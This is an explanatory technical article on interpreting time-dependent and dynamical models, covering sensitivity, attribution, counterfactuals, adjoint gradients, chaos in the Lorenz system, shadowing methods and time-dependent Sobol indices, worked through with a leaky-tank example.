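# Post-hoc explanation of time-dependent and dynamical models

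## Time-dependent models and the ways of explaining them

A time-dependent model describes or predicts a process that unfolds in time, such as the weather, the flow of a river or the course of an illness. Some of these models are equations that scientists derived from physical laws. Many newer ones are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from recorded data and have too many parameters for anyone to read. A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained model behaves, based on probing it from outside without changing it. An analyst may change an input slightly and observe the output, assign each input a share of the output, or look for an input that would have led to a different result. Researchers developed most of these techniques on still images and tables of fixed data. In a process that unfolds in time, an early input affects the outcome only through everything that happens in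 between, so there can be more than one correct answer to how much it mattered.

### States, trajectories and rollouts

One small equation is enough to show most of this:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t)

Let x(t) be the litres of water in a leaky tank at hour t, and u(t) the litres that someone pours in during the following hour. The tank loses a tenth of its contents every hour. The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment. The tank's state is the single number x(t), while a weather model's state contains millions of numbers. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states over time.

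The equation is a one-step model, since it gives the next state from the present one. Looking further ahead takes a *rollout*: running the model repeatedly and feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Suppose the tank starts with 10 litres and the three inflows are 0, 5 and 1. The rollout gives 9, then 13.1, then 12.79 litres. Substituting each step into the next yields the last value directly:

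x(3) = 0.729 x(0) + 0.81 u(0) + 0.9 u(1) + u(2)

In the rollout, an extra litre at the start leaves an extra 0.729 litres at hour 3. This is the mediated effect of the starting level, which passes through the later values. If an analyst instead gives the one-step model the recorded value of x(2) and then changes x(0), the predicted level at hour 3 does not change, because x(2) already contains whatever x(0) contributed. This zero is the direct effect of the starting level, with later values held fixed.

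### What goes in and what comes out

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) surveys surrogates, the fast learned models that stand in for slow simulators, and points out that "time-series model" covers several different arrangements. Four of them matter here.

- A series goes in and one label comes out. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, trained a network of this kind on AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits, to tell female from male speakers by their recordings of the word "nine".
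- A series goes in and a series comes out. PatchTST, a neural forecaster, cuts the past of a series into short segments and predicts how the series continues.
- Fixed parameters go in and a curve comes out. HBV-SASK, a hydrological model, turns a handful of numbers about snow, soil and drainage into a curve of river flow, given a fixed weather record.
- Fields in space and time go in, and fields come out. GraphCast, a weather emulator from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts it six hours ahead, and reaches ten days by rollout.

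The tank example fits more than one of these cases. With an alarm that sounds above 12 litres, the model maps a series of inflows to a label, and if we treat the 0.9 as an unknown parameter, it maps that one number to a curve.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

The effect of the 0.9 is visible without a post-hoc method. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the word "interpretable" for models like this, whose logic their designers specify explicitly and keep small enough for people to follow. They prefer such models where feasible, but many modern models have no known readable equivalent, so post-hoc methods are often the only option. Some models fall in between. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) counts PatchTST's segments as an aid to interpretation. It also lists attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that indicate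 how heavily it draws on each time step, but notes that researchers still dispute whether those weights explain anything.

The distinction is less clear for dynamical models than it looks. Palar and colleagues give the example of the Lorenz system, whose equations are simple and fully visible but whose behaviour defies human intuition. Reading a one-step rule is not enough to understand its rollout, so people probe even equation-based models from outside.

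### Four kinds of question

*Local sensitivity* asks how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Write F for the model, z₁, …, zₙ for its inputs and y = F(z) for a single output. The sensitivity to input i is the gradient component

∂F(z) / ∂zᵢ

In the tank, these derivatives are the coefficients in the formula for x(3), and the latest inflow has the largest. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the same kind of derivative for an image classifier, that of its score with respect to each pixel. They displayed the magnitudes as a "saliency map", which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the score.

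A derivative describes a model's behaviour only near the current input, so it can be badly misleading as an explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0.

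*Attribution* asks a different thing: how to divide the output, or its difference from a reference output, among the inputs. The reference comes from a baseline input z′. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ(z) = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(z′ + α(z − z′))/∂zᵢ dα

This gives the amount that input i contributes to F(z) − F(z′), and the contributions of all the inputs add up exactly to that difference. In the flat-topped example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of one half by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

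The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. It answers how much the expected output changes, on average over all orders in which one could reveal the inputs, when input i becomes known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this formula. Computing v(S) properly requires knowing how the hidden inputs depend on the revealed ones. Lundberg and Lee describe an optional shortcut, which is to assume that the inputs are independent. The number of sets is also a problem, since it doubles with every added input, and a recording of a thousand time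 steps has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Software therefore samples or approximates.

Both methods have uniqueness proofs. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three properties they consider desirable in an additive explanation. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then established uniqueness under several other sets of axioms. The two methods can still disagree. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the first number with the whole result because that number sets the minimum, whereas the Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".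 The axioms therefore seem to make each method's assumptions explicit, but not to determine which method to use.

*Global sensitivity* drops the single case and looks across the whole range of possible inputs. Treat the inputs as random quantities X₁, …, Xₙ. The first-order Sobol index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

The first-order Sobol index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned the true value of Xᵢ. The total index also includes every interaction involving Xᵢ. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) presents both indices for independent inputs and a single-number output. It also reports that estimating the index of one input to within 10 per cent can take ten thousand model runs, which is one reason engineers build surrogates.

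The tank makes the differences concrete. The last column assumes that all four inputs are independent and equally uncertain.

| Input | Value | Gradient of x(3) | Attribution, baseline: empty tank, no inflow | Attribution, baseline: 10 litres, no inflow | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(0) | 10 | 0.729 | 7.29 | 0 | 18% |
| u(0) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| u(1) | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 27% |
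| u(2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The starting level has the smallest gradient but the largest attribution when the baseline is an empty tank. When the baseline already holds 10 litres, the starting level's attribution is zero. The Sobol column depends just as much on a choice, in this case how uncertain each input is assumed to be. If the starting level's standard deviation is three times that of each inflow, its share rises from 18 to 66 per cent, though the model is the same.

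A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Their definition requires that "all other variables had remained constant". For the tank with its alarm at 12 litres, a counterfactual might be that an inflow of 3 litres in the second hour, instead of 5, would have left 11.1 litres at hour 2 and 10.99 at hour 3, so the alarm would not have sounded. This holds if the later states can change with the inflow. If "all other variables" includes the recorded x(2), the smaller inflow changes nothing and the alarm still sounds. A loan form records an applicant's income and address at one time, so Wachter and colleagues could define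 their counterfactual without making this choice. They do note that changing several variables together, such as income and career, can make the imagined case more realistic.

### Why time makes these methods harder to use

Values in a time series come in a fixed order and usually resemble their neighbours. Methods that hide or replace inputs one at a time ignore both facts, and can give a model off-manifold inputs, which are combinations of values that the real process never produces. Peter and colleagues reviewed six packages that support time-series classifiers and found 51 explanation methods, only 16 of which their developers described as made for time series. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tested methods on artificial data with known answers and found that explanations generally matched those answers better for tables than for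 time series. It attributes one method's weak results to treating each time step as an independent feature. The tables were also simpler, however, which may explain part of the gap.

A single time step is sometimes the wrong unit for an explanation. When Peter and colleagues explained their speaker classifier moment by moment, the relevance was scattered over the peaks of the sound wave, which would have told a reader very little. When they expressed the same explanation in frequencies, the relevance was concentrated in the ranges where adult female voices (165 to 255 hertz) and male voices (90 to 155 hertz) have their fundamental pitch. They show one recording of each kind, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

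Early inputs also act through later states, and a flat list of one score per time step cannot show this path. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) even argues that flat scores cannot faithfully explain the overall behaviour of any time-series model.

The formulas above all assume that the output is a single number, but it may also be a curve. *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (Langbein, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that predicts an intensive-care patient's blood lactate over 24 hours. One input governs an early shock at around hour 10. Its influence spreads over the neighbouring hours, and a clinician may care about the whole phase rather than any single moment. The usual practice of explaining each hour separately treats the hours as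 unrelated. Averaging the curve into one number makes the formulas above applicable again, but loses the timing. In the tank example, raising the retained fraction from 0.9 to 0.91 raises the level by about 0.10 litres at hour 1, 0.18 at hour 2 and 0.30 at hour 3, so the sensitivity is itself a curve.

### Two fields with one subject

Engineers studied these questions well before machine learning researchers did. According to Iooss and Lemaître, sensitivity analysis began with partial derivatives around a nominal point, which climate and ocean modellers computed with adjoint methods that propagate an output's sensitivity backward to its inputs. Global methods followed from the late 1980s. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper from the modelling community, cites guidelines, including the European Commission's, that make sensitivity analysis part of good modelling practice.

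Machine-learning researchers worked largely apart from this. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis and that both communities would gain by treating it as one. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions. A learning procedure takes data and settings and returns a model, and an explanation procedure takes the model and some data and returns an explanation. Explaining any link in the chain means measuring how its output depends on its input, which sensitivity analysts already do for systems of every kind.

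Scholbeck and colleagues give historical examples of work duplicated between sensitivity analysis and machine learning. Wassily Hoeffding introduced the function decomposition behind Sobol's indices in 1948, and machine learning researchers later redeveloped part of the idea as partial dependence, the average prediction as one input varies. "Ablation analysis", which changes a learning algorithm's settings step by step, closely resembles engineers' one-factor-at-a-time designs. Scholbeck and colleagues also think that machine learning has neglected useful practices, such as screening inputs with few model runs before computing precise indices. In a flood model from Iooss and Lemaître's review, 45 model runs were enough to set aside three of the eight inputs using the Morris method, which moves one input at a time from several random starting points. For time-dependent models, the most relevant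 method to borrow may be the hydrologists Hoshin Gupta and Saman Razavi's matrix, which records the derivative with respect to each input at many time steps.

Later work has strengthened the mathematical case. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) places variance decompositions and Shapley values in one framework, which Langbein and colleagues extend to curves, with existing Sobol indices over time as a special case. Higgs (2026) notes that the saliency gradients of neural networks closely resemble the adjoint sensitivities that weather forecasters use. Sensitivity analysis has also been applied to AI models. In *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) present an extension of global sensitivity analysis to these models and report that it needs much less computation than SHAP.

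Scholbeck and colleagues address the objection that sensitivity analysis is too small a field for machine learning researchers to bother with. They answer that researchers should credit earlier work regardless of the field's size, and that a shared vocabulary would help in any case. They concede that some conceivable interpretations may not fit their scheme, and that a model's predictions alone cannot show whether an input causes the real outcome, as opposed to the predicted one.

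For time series, the most serious difficulty is that inputs depend on one another. An engineer can run a physical simulator on inputs from anywhere in the permitted range and reasonably expect its equations to hold. A learned model's training data, however, cover only the combinations of inputs that occurred, and its predictions for other combinations may not reflect any real process. Scholbeck and colleagues doubt the value of explaining a model where it no longer describes anything real, though they grant some force to the argument that an extrapolated prediction is still a true fact about the model. For methods that allow it, they suggest computing derivatives only where the training data are dense.

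## How sensitivity travels along a trajectory, and why chaos limits it

### A product of one-step derivatives

Let s(t) be the state at step t, a list of n numbers, and let the one-step model be s(t+1) = f(s(t), θ), where θ is a fixed parameter such as the fraction of water that the tank retains. A small change in s(t) changes the next state through the *Jacobian* J(t). This is an n-by-n table of derivatives, and its entry in row i and column j is the change in component i of the next state per unit change in component j of the present one. Each further step multiplies the change by its own Jacobian, so the chain rule gives

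∂s(T)/∂s(0) = J(T−1) · J(T−2) · … · J(1) · J(0)

The tank's state is a single number and every Jacobian is 0.9. Over ten steps the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the mediated effect of an extra litre at the start is about 0.35 litres at hour 10. Explaining only the last step, from x(9) to x(10), gives its direct effect, which is zero. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Explaining GraphCast's one-step network covers only six hours of weather, while explaining a ten-day forecast means differentiating through forty steps.

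A parameter acts at every step, and its sensitivity is therefore a sum. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, write it out in full for a loss. For the final state it is

ds(T)/dθ = Σₖ J(T−1) · … · J(k+1) · ∂f/∂θ at step k

Each term is the parameter's effect at one step, carried forward to the end. If the tank starts with 10 litres and nobody adds water, all ten terms equal 3.87, because a change in θ at an earlier hour affects more water but its effect has longer to fade. The terms sum to 38.7 litres per unit of θ. Raising the retained fraction from 0.9 to 0.91 should therefore add about 0.39 litres at hour 10, and the actual increase is 0.41.

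### The adjoint model and backpropagation

Suppose only one output y matters, for example the temperature in one city at the end of a forecast. Let g be the row of derivatives of y with respect to the final state. The sensitivity of y to the initial state is then

g · J(T−1) · … · J(1) · J(0)

The matrices can be multiplied starting from either end with the same result, but the amount of computation differs greatly. The tangent-linear model starts from the right and carries a chosen small initial change forward, δs(t+1) = J(t) δs(t). One pass gives the effect of that change on the whole final state. The adjoint model starts from the left and carries the output's sensitivity backward, λ(t) = J(t)ᵀ λ(t+1), where λ(T) is g written as a column and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. One pass gives the effect of every component of the initial state on the single output.

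Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training neural networks, uses the same backward recursion. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*, write out both methods for a time-stepping solver and show that their updates are the same. Adjoint sensitivities and saliency gradients, which Higgs notes are similar, are therefore identical when the model and output are the same.

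For a model with a million inputs and one output, computing the gradient takes a million passes of the tangent-linear model but only one of the adjoint. Sapienza and colleagues use the term "cheap gradient principle" for the fact that a gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation of one model run, however many inputs there are. However, the adjoint's backward pass needs the states of the forward run in reverse order, and storing all N of them takes about N times the memory of a single step. Checkpointing stores only some states and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them, which according to Metz and colleagues can reduce the factor to about √N.

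A program can also differentiate every line correctly and still return the wrong derivative. Sapienza and colleagues give an example with two equations whose solution happens to stay constant. Their solver chose its step size by estimating the error in the solution. That estimate was zero, so the solver did not control the error in the derivative, which came out as 6,278 instead of the correct 212.7.

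### Shrinking products and early inputs

When the Jacobians shrink changes in the state, their product shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. An extra litre in the tank shrinks to 0.00003 litres after a hundred hours. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs* (2018) derives the same pattern for recurrent neural networks, which update an internal state at each step of a sequence. The variance of a signal backpropagated through T steps scales as χ to the power T, where χ depends on how the designer sets the initial weights. Gradients vanish when χ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1. A saliency map of a network with vanishing gradients will highlight the last few time steps almost regardless of the data.

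A vanishing gradient is correct for the tank, because early inputs stop affecting it. In other systems, the gradient vanishes even though the early input determines the outcome. Take the rule x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), which pushes any positive number towards 0.96 and any negative number towards −0.96. Starting from 0.5, the derivative of x(10) with respect to x(0) is about 0.0000002, yet the sign of x(0) alone determines where the system ends up. A recurrent network that stores a yes-or-no fact by settling into one of two stable states would behave the same way, and a gradient map would give almost no weight to the moment when the network stored the fact. The problem is the same as with the flat-topped function of Sundararajan and colleagues, except that here the dynamics create the flat part.

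### Growing products: the Lorenz system

The Lorenz system of 1963 is a simplified model of fluid moving between a warm plate and a cooler one:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

The variable z is related to the heat flow between the plates, and ρ is proportional to their temperature difference. With the usual values σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28, the system is chaotic. The trajectory stays within a bounded region, called the attractor, but nearby trajectories separate exponentially. The rate of separation, averaged along the attractor, is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Here it is about 0.906 per unit of time, which makes the Lyapunov time about 1.1 units. At this average rate, a small error grows 1.25 times by t = 0.25 and about 8,600 times by t = 10, but it can grow faster or shrink for a while depending on where the trajectory is.

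The derivative of 8,600 is correct, but only for tiny perturbations. An initial error of 0.000001 grows to about 0.009 by t = 10, much as the derivative predicts. For an error of 0.01, the derivative predicts a difference of 86, which is impossible because z stays between 0 and about 50. The real difference stops growing once the two trajectories are as far apart as two random points on the attractor, and a linear equation cannot represent that. Making the perturbation ten thousand times smaller extends the period over which the derivative is useful by only about ten time units. The same limit applies to gradients of weather models and to counterfactuals about any single chaotic trajectory.

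Learned models have the same problem if they learn chaotic dynamics. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) classifies recurrent networks as stable, marginal or chaotic by the sign of their largest Lyapunov exponent, and notes that backward gradients share properties with the forward dynamics. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that loss gradients must diverge if a network's internal states settle on a chaotic attractor. The theorem covers all the popular recurrent designs, including the LSTM, which was designed to keep gradients stable. A recurrent emulator that faithfully reproduces a chaotic system will therefore have diverging gradients over long rollouts.

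### Why differentiating one long run fails

Climate scientists often want to know how a long-time average responds to a parameter, not where one trajectory is at t = 100. Averages of chaotic systems are usually stable even though individual trajectories are not. It seems natural to compute the response by running the model for a long time, averaging the output and differentiating that average with respect to the parameter.

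Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, tried this on the Lorenz system, with the average of z as the output and ρ as the parameter. Across runs at many values of ρ, the long-time average rose almost linearly with ρ, with a slope of about 0.96. They then computed the exact gradient of the average for runs of four lengths.

| Length of run | Part of the attractor covered | Gradient of mean z with respect to ρ |
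|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | part of one orbit | too small |
| 0.44 | one orbit | often reasonable, with errors of around 100% |
| 2.26 | several orbits | peaks near ±10,000 |
| 131.36 | about a hundred orbits | around 10¹⁰⁰ |

The shortest runs fail because the parameter ρ appears only in the equation for y, so a change in it takes time to reach z. At first the gradient of the average is about x(0)²t²/6, which depends on the starting point and contains no information about the long-term response. Lea and colleagues see the same problem in M. C. G. Hall's 1986 adjoint analysis of an atmospheric model. Hall's ten-day runs gave a warming of 0.12 °C for doubled carbon dioxide, compared with 1.5 to 4.5 °C in models that let the ocean respond. Hall had fixed the sea surface temperatures, but even if they had been free to change, they would have needed far more than ten days to adjust.

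The long runs fail because of chaos. Over a run of length 2.26, raising ρ from 57 to 57.175 sends the system along a quite different path, and the average of z goes down instead of up. A graph of the average against ρ is full of such wiggles. Lea and colleagues found that the wiggles become smaller as the run gets longer, in proportion to 1/√t, while their slopes grow exponentially. An invented function with the same behaviour shows what goes wrong:

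A(ρ, T) = ρ + sin(e^T ρ)/√T

As T grows, the second term vanishes and A approaches ρ, whose slope is 1. But the derivative of A is 1 + e^T cos(e^T ρ)/√T, which swings between ever larger positive and negative values. Differentiating before taking the limit therefore doesn't give the slope of 1, and more computing power doesn't help.

Lea and colleagues took this result to suggest that the infinite-time average might be continuous in ρ but have no derivative anywhere, like Weierstrass's jagged functions. Blonigan and Wang (2017), in *Multiple Shooting Shadowing for Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, argue that the derivative appears to exist for the Lorenz system and that the error comes from swapping the two limits. Later numerical evidence favours Blonigan and Wang, because slopes measured by comparing long runs vary smoothly with ρ. But those comparisons changed ρ by half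 a unit in each direction, so they could not detect finer roughness.

Comparing long runs at two values of ρ, the "direct" method, does work. *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model* reports the same contrast in a more realistic setting, where the direct method converged with and without chaos but the adjoint converged only without it. However, the direct method needs new runs for every parameter, which the adjoint was meant to avoid.

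As a compromise, Lea and colleagues also cut the run of length 131 into 299 segments of length 0.44, computed an adjoint gradient for each and averaged them. This took no more computing than the single gradient of 10¹⁰⁰, and the results scattered within about 10 per cent of the true slope. Below ρ = 40 the average was also too low, because the segments were too short to capture the full response. Longer segments reduced this bias but increased the scatter. Lea and colleagues acknowledge that a large model with many chaotic timescales may have no suitable segment length. Blonigan and Wang add that in later tests the average converged more slowly than ordinary random sampling.

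### Shadowing

Conventional sensitivity analysis compares two runs that start from the same state. Sensitivities of long-time averages do not need a shared starting state if the system is *ergodic*, because the average is then the same from almost any start. The run with the changed parameter can therefore start from a different state, chosen so that it stays close to the original run throughout. This new run is called a shadow trajectory.

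A one-variable equation shows why this helps. Let v be the displacement caused by a unit change in a parameter, and suppose dv/dt = 0.906v + 1. If the runs with and without the change start from the same state, v(0) = 0 and the displacement reaches about 9,500 by t = 10. If v starts at −1.10 instead, the two terms cancel and v stays at −1.10. Both solutions are exact and differ only in their starting value.

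In a real system, nobody knows the right starting value in advance. *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* (2012) introduced a way to approximate it. For the Lorenz system, with state u = (x, y, z) and f now denoting the right-hand sides of the three equations, the method has four steps.

1. Run the model at the chosen ρ for a long time T and record the trajectory u(t).
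2. Write down the equation for the displacement v(t) of the shadow per unit change in ρ: dv/dt = (∂f/∂u)v + ∂f/∂ρ + ηf. The last term lets the shadow run slightly faster or slower than the original, since the two would otherwise drift apart along the path.
3. Leave v(0) free. Of all the solutions, take the one that makes the average of |v|² + α²η² as small as possible, where α is a chosen weight. An exponentially growing solution would make this average enormous, so the minimum excludes it.
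4. Average the z-component of v over the run, and add the average of η(z − z̄), where z̄ is the mean of z, to correct for the change in speed.

*Least Squares Shadowing method for sensitivity analysis of differential equations* (2015) tests the method on a case with a known answer. It replaces z in the equations by z − z₀, which shifts the whole attractor up by z₀. Every trajectory then has an exact shadow, displaced by v = (0, 0, 1) per unit of z₀, and the mean of z rises at the same rate. The algorithm recovers this displacement to machine precision near the middle of the run.

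For the response of mean z to ρ, the 2012 method gave accurate and consistent gradients when ρ was between 24.74 and 31. *Sensitivity analysis on chaotic dynamical system by Non-Intrusive Least Square Shadowing (NILSS)* (2016) reports a value of about 1 at every ρ tested, from 2 to 45, with some scatter once the system became chaotic. The most careful measurement, 1.017 at ρ = 28, is by Lasagna, Sharma and Meyers (2018) in *Periodic Shadowing Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Systems*. Their variant requires the displacement to be the same at the beginning and end of the run, which also rules out exponential growth. Lea and colleagues' figure of 0.96 does not conflict with theirs, because it comes from a straight line fitted over a much wider range of ρ.

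Lasagna and colleagues found that direct comparison of long runs at ρ = 28 gave a slope about 2 per cent lower than every shadowing method, and the gap persisted over hundreds of thousands of repetitions. They attribute it to the Lorenz system not being quite *uniformly hyperbolic*, as the theorem that guarantees a shadow requires. In a uniformly hyperbolic system, the directions of growth and shrinkage stay clearly separate everywhere on the attractor. In the Lorenz system, small changes in ρ create and destroy some of the periodic orbits. The computed shadow may then lie close to the new attractor without belonging to it, and its average may not be typical. When they instead varied a parameter that only stretches the attractor vertically, shadowing and direct comparison agreed.

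An error of 2 per cent would not matter for most explanations, but the error may not stay small in larger systems, most of which are not uniformly hyperbolic either. Many researchers rely on the "chaotic hypothesis", a conjecture that large chaotic systems behave as if they were hyperbolic. *Hyperbolicity, shadowing directions and sensitivity analysis of a turbulent three-dimensional flow* (Ni, 2017) offers some support, though from only one weakly turbulent flow. Ni simulated air flowing past a cylinder, with a state of 1.9 million numbers on the coarser of two grids, and showed that the flow was not uniformly hyperbolic, but still obtained shadowing directions that gave correct sensitivities. Lasagna and colleagues mention a smaller system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, for which shadowing broke down, and they consider it speculative for now to justify shadowing with the hypothesis.

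The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The original method solves for the displacement at all time steps at once. For a simulation of swirling flow with 11,090 state variables and 2,000 time steps, Blonigan and Wang report a linear system of 22 million rows, which took 2,000 processor cores about 17 hours to solve. Their multiple shooting version constrains the displacement only at checkpoints, which can be hundreds of steps apart. The non-intrusive version works only with the growing directions, and Ni reports that it can be thousands of times faster than the original. Shawki and Papadakis (2018), in *A Preconditioned Multiple Shooting Shadowing Algorithm for the Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that the non-intrusive version still needs at least one tangent-linear run for each positive Lyapunov exponent, and strongly turbulent flows probably have a great many.

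### Gradients through simulators and learned systems

Metz and colleagues showed that the same difficulty arises in machine learning, in systems that few people think of as chaotic. They differentiated through a simulated walking robot controlled by a neural network, a learned optimiser training a small image classifier, and a simulation that packs disks into a box. In the robot experiment, the loss varied smoothly with the network's parameters over a few time steps but became jagged over more. Averaging over random runs made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging N gradients reduces their error only by a factor of √N, so the number of gradients needed also grows exponentially and soon becomes impractical.

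They traced the growth to the Jacobians. With randomly initialised weights, many eigenvalues of the robot's one-step Jacobian were larger than 1 in magnitude, and the gradients exploded. In the same simulator, with those weights divided by a hundred, the eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradients stayed under control. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) gives a plainer example with a simulated chain thrown at a wall. After one bounce the chain flies away, and the spread of the gradients across slightly different launches stays flat for as long as the simulation runs. When the chain is thrown between two walls, the spread keeps growing. An analyst therefore has to check the particular trajectories that need explaining, not just whether the model is chaotic in general, for example by recomputing the gradient from slightly different starting points.

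The remedies that work for training are less suitable for explanation. Truncated backpropagation cuts the backward pass into shorter pieces. When Metz and colleagues trained the robot over 400 steps, the full gradient never produced a useful walk, but a narrow range of truncation lengths did. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) also uses truncation, with short segments. A biased gradient is acceptable in training if the robot ends up walking, but in an explanation the gradient is the result. Truncation assigns zero to every input before the cut, whatever its real effect.

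Clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, did not help with the robot at any setting. *PIPPS* (2019) had already argued that clipping cannot help once the gradient has become essentially random. Engineers can also soften the collisions in a simulator, which gives clean derivatives, but of slightly inaccurate physics. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which the gradient varies more as the simulated contact gets closer to real physics.

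Metz and colleagues recommend trying black-box estimates, which perturb the parameters at random, rerun the model and compare the outcomes. These estimates give the gradient of a smoothed outcome and vary much less under chaos, but they become inefficient as the number of parameters grows. They are also useful for explanation because the analyst must choose the size of the perturbation and can match it to changes that might really happen, whereas a derivative of 8,600 that holds only for changes below a thousandth is rarely useful.

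More recent work tries to combine the approaches. *Path-Kernel Method for Differentiating Unstable Diffusions* (2025) explains that following a perturbation along each path takes a prohibitive amount of computation under chaos, and combines that technique with kernel differentiation, which uses the known probabilities of the system's random noise. *Divergence-kernel method for linear responses of densities and generative models* (2025) criticises both shadowing and clipping for introducing systematic errors. However, kernel differentiation works only for systems with randomness in them. *No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems* (2023) used it to compute how a chaotic neural network responds to a parameter without any backpropagation, but had to assume noise at every layer, so the answer may be systematically wrong if the original network has no such noise.

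## Global sensitivity when the output is a curve

Derivatives along a trajectory can grow so large that they describe the effects of only minute changes in the inputs. Sobol indices avoid this problem because they don't use derivatives. To compute them, an analyst draws many sets of inputs from their assumed ranges, runs the model on each set, and divides the variance of the results among the inputs. As defined so far, however, the indices apply to a single number, not a curve such as the number of infected people during an epidemic.

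### One index at each moment

The simplest extension computes a separate index at every time. For a model f(t, X) with independent inputs X₁, …, Xₙ, let D(t) be the variance of the output at time t, and let Dᵢ(t) = Var(E[f(t, X) | Xᵢ]) be the part due to Xᵢ alone. The pointwise index is

Sᵢ(t) = Dᵢ(t) / D(t)

In the curve f(t) = A e^(−t) + 0.1 B, let A and B be independent, each with a variance of 1. A could be the initial size of a disturbance that dies away, and B could set a small permanent offset. The variance due to A is e^(−2t), and the variance due to B is 0.01 at all times. B's pointwise index is 1 per cent at t = 0, 50 per cent at t = 2.3 and 99.5 per cent at t = 5. The index rises because the total variance falls from 1.01 to about 0.01, so a plot of it can wrongly suggest that B's effect is growing.

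The pointwise index divides by a different variance at each time, so its values at different times are not comparable. Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017) call this the "yardstick" problem in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*. They also criticise the index for treating outputs at different times as unrelated. An input that raises the whole curve can have the same pointwise indices as one that raises the first half and lowers the second.

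Alexanderian and colleagues use the example of a damped oscillator, a weight on a spring whose swings gradually die down. The damping rate, the frequency and the starting displacement are all uncertain. The pointwise indices change order several times, and the damping rate appears to gain influence throughout, but they call that rise largely an artefact. According to the formula for the motion, at t = 10 the most weakly damped oscillator in their range still swings about twelve times as far as the most strongly damped one. Damping therefore accounts for much of the remaining variance, even though the wider of those two swings is only about 2 per cent of the starting displacement.

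The pointwise index is still the right choice when only one moment matters, as with the water level when a ship is due. Researchers also still plot it over time, as *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) does for a vegetation model. Such a plot is much easier to read with the variance D(t) drawn beside it.

### Integrating before dividing

The generalised index adds up the variances over the whole period first and divides afterwards:

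Gᵢ = ∫₀ᵀ Dᵢ(t) dt / ∫₀ᵀ D(t) dt

*Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (2013) introduced the index in a more general form, and Alexanderian and colleagues proved that it reduces to this ratio for a time-dependent output. *Derivative-based global sensitivity analysis for models with high-dimensional inputs and functional outputs* (2019) expresses the index as an average of the pointwise indices weighted by D(t), so times when the curves barely differ contribute little.

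A third possibility is to integrate the curve itself and compute an ordinary Sobol index for the result. In the example, the three indices give B very different shares.

| Index | B's share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, at t = 5 | 99.5% | Why do the curves differ at t = 5? |
| Generalised, from 0 to 5 | 9% | Why do the curves differ over the whole period? |
| Index of the time integral, from 0 to 5 | 20% | Why do the accumulated totals differ? |

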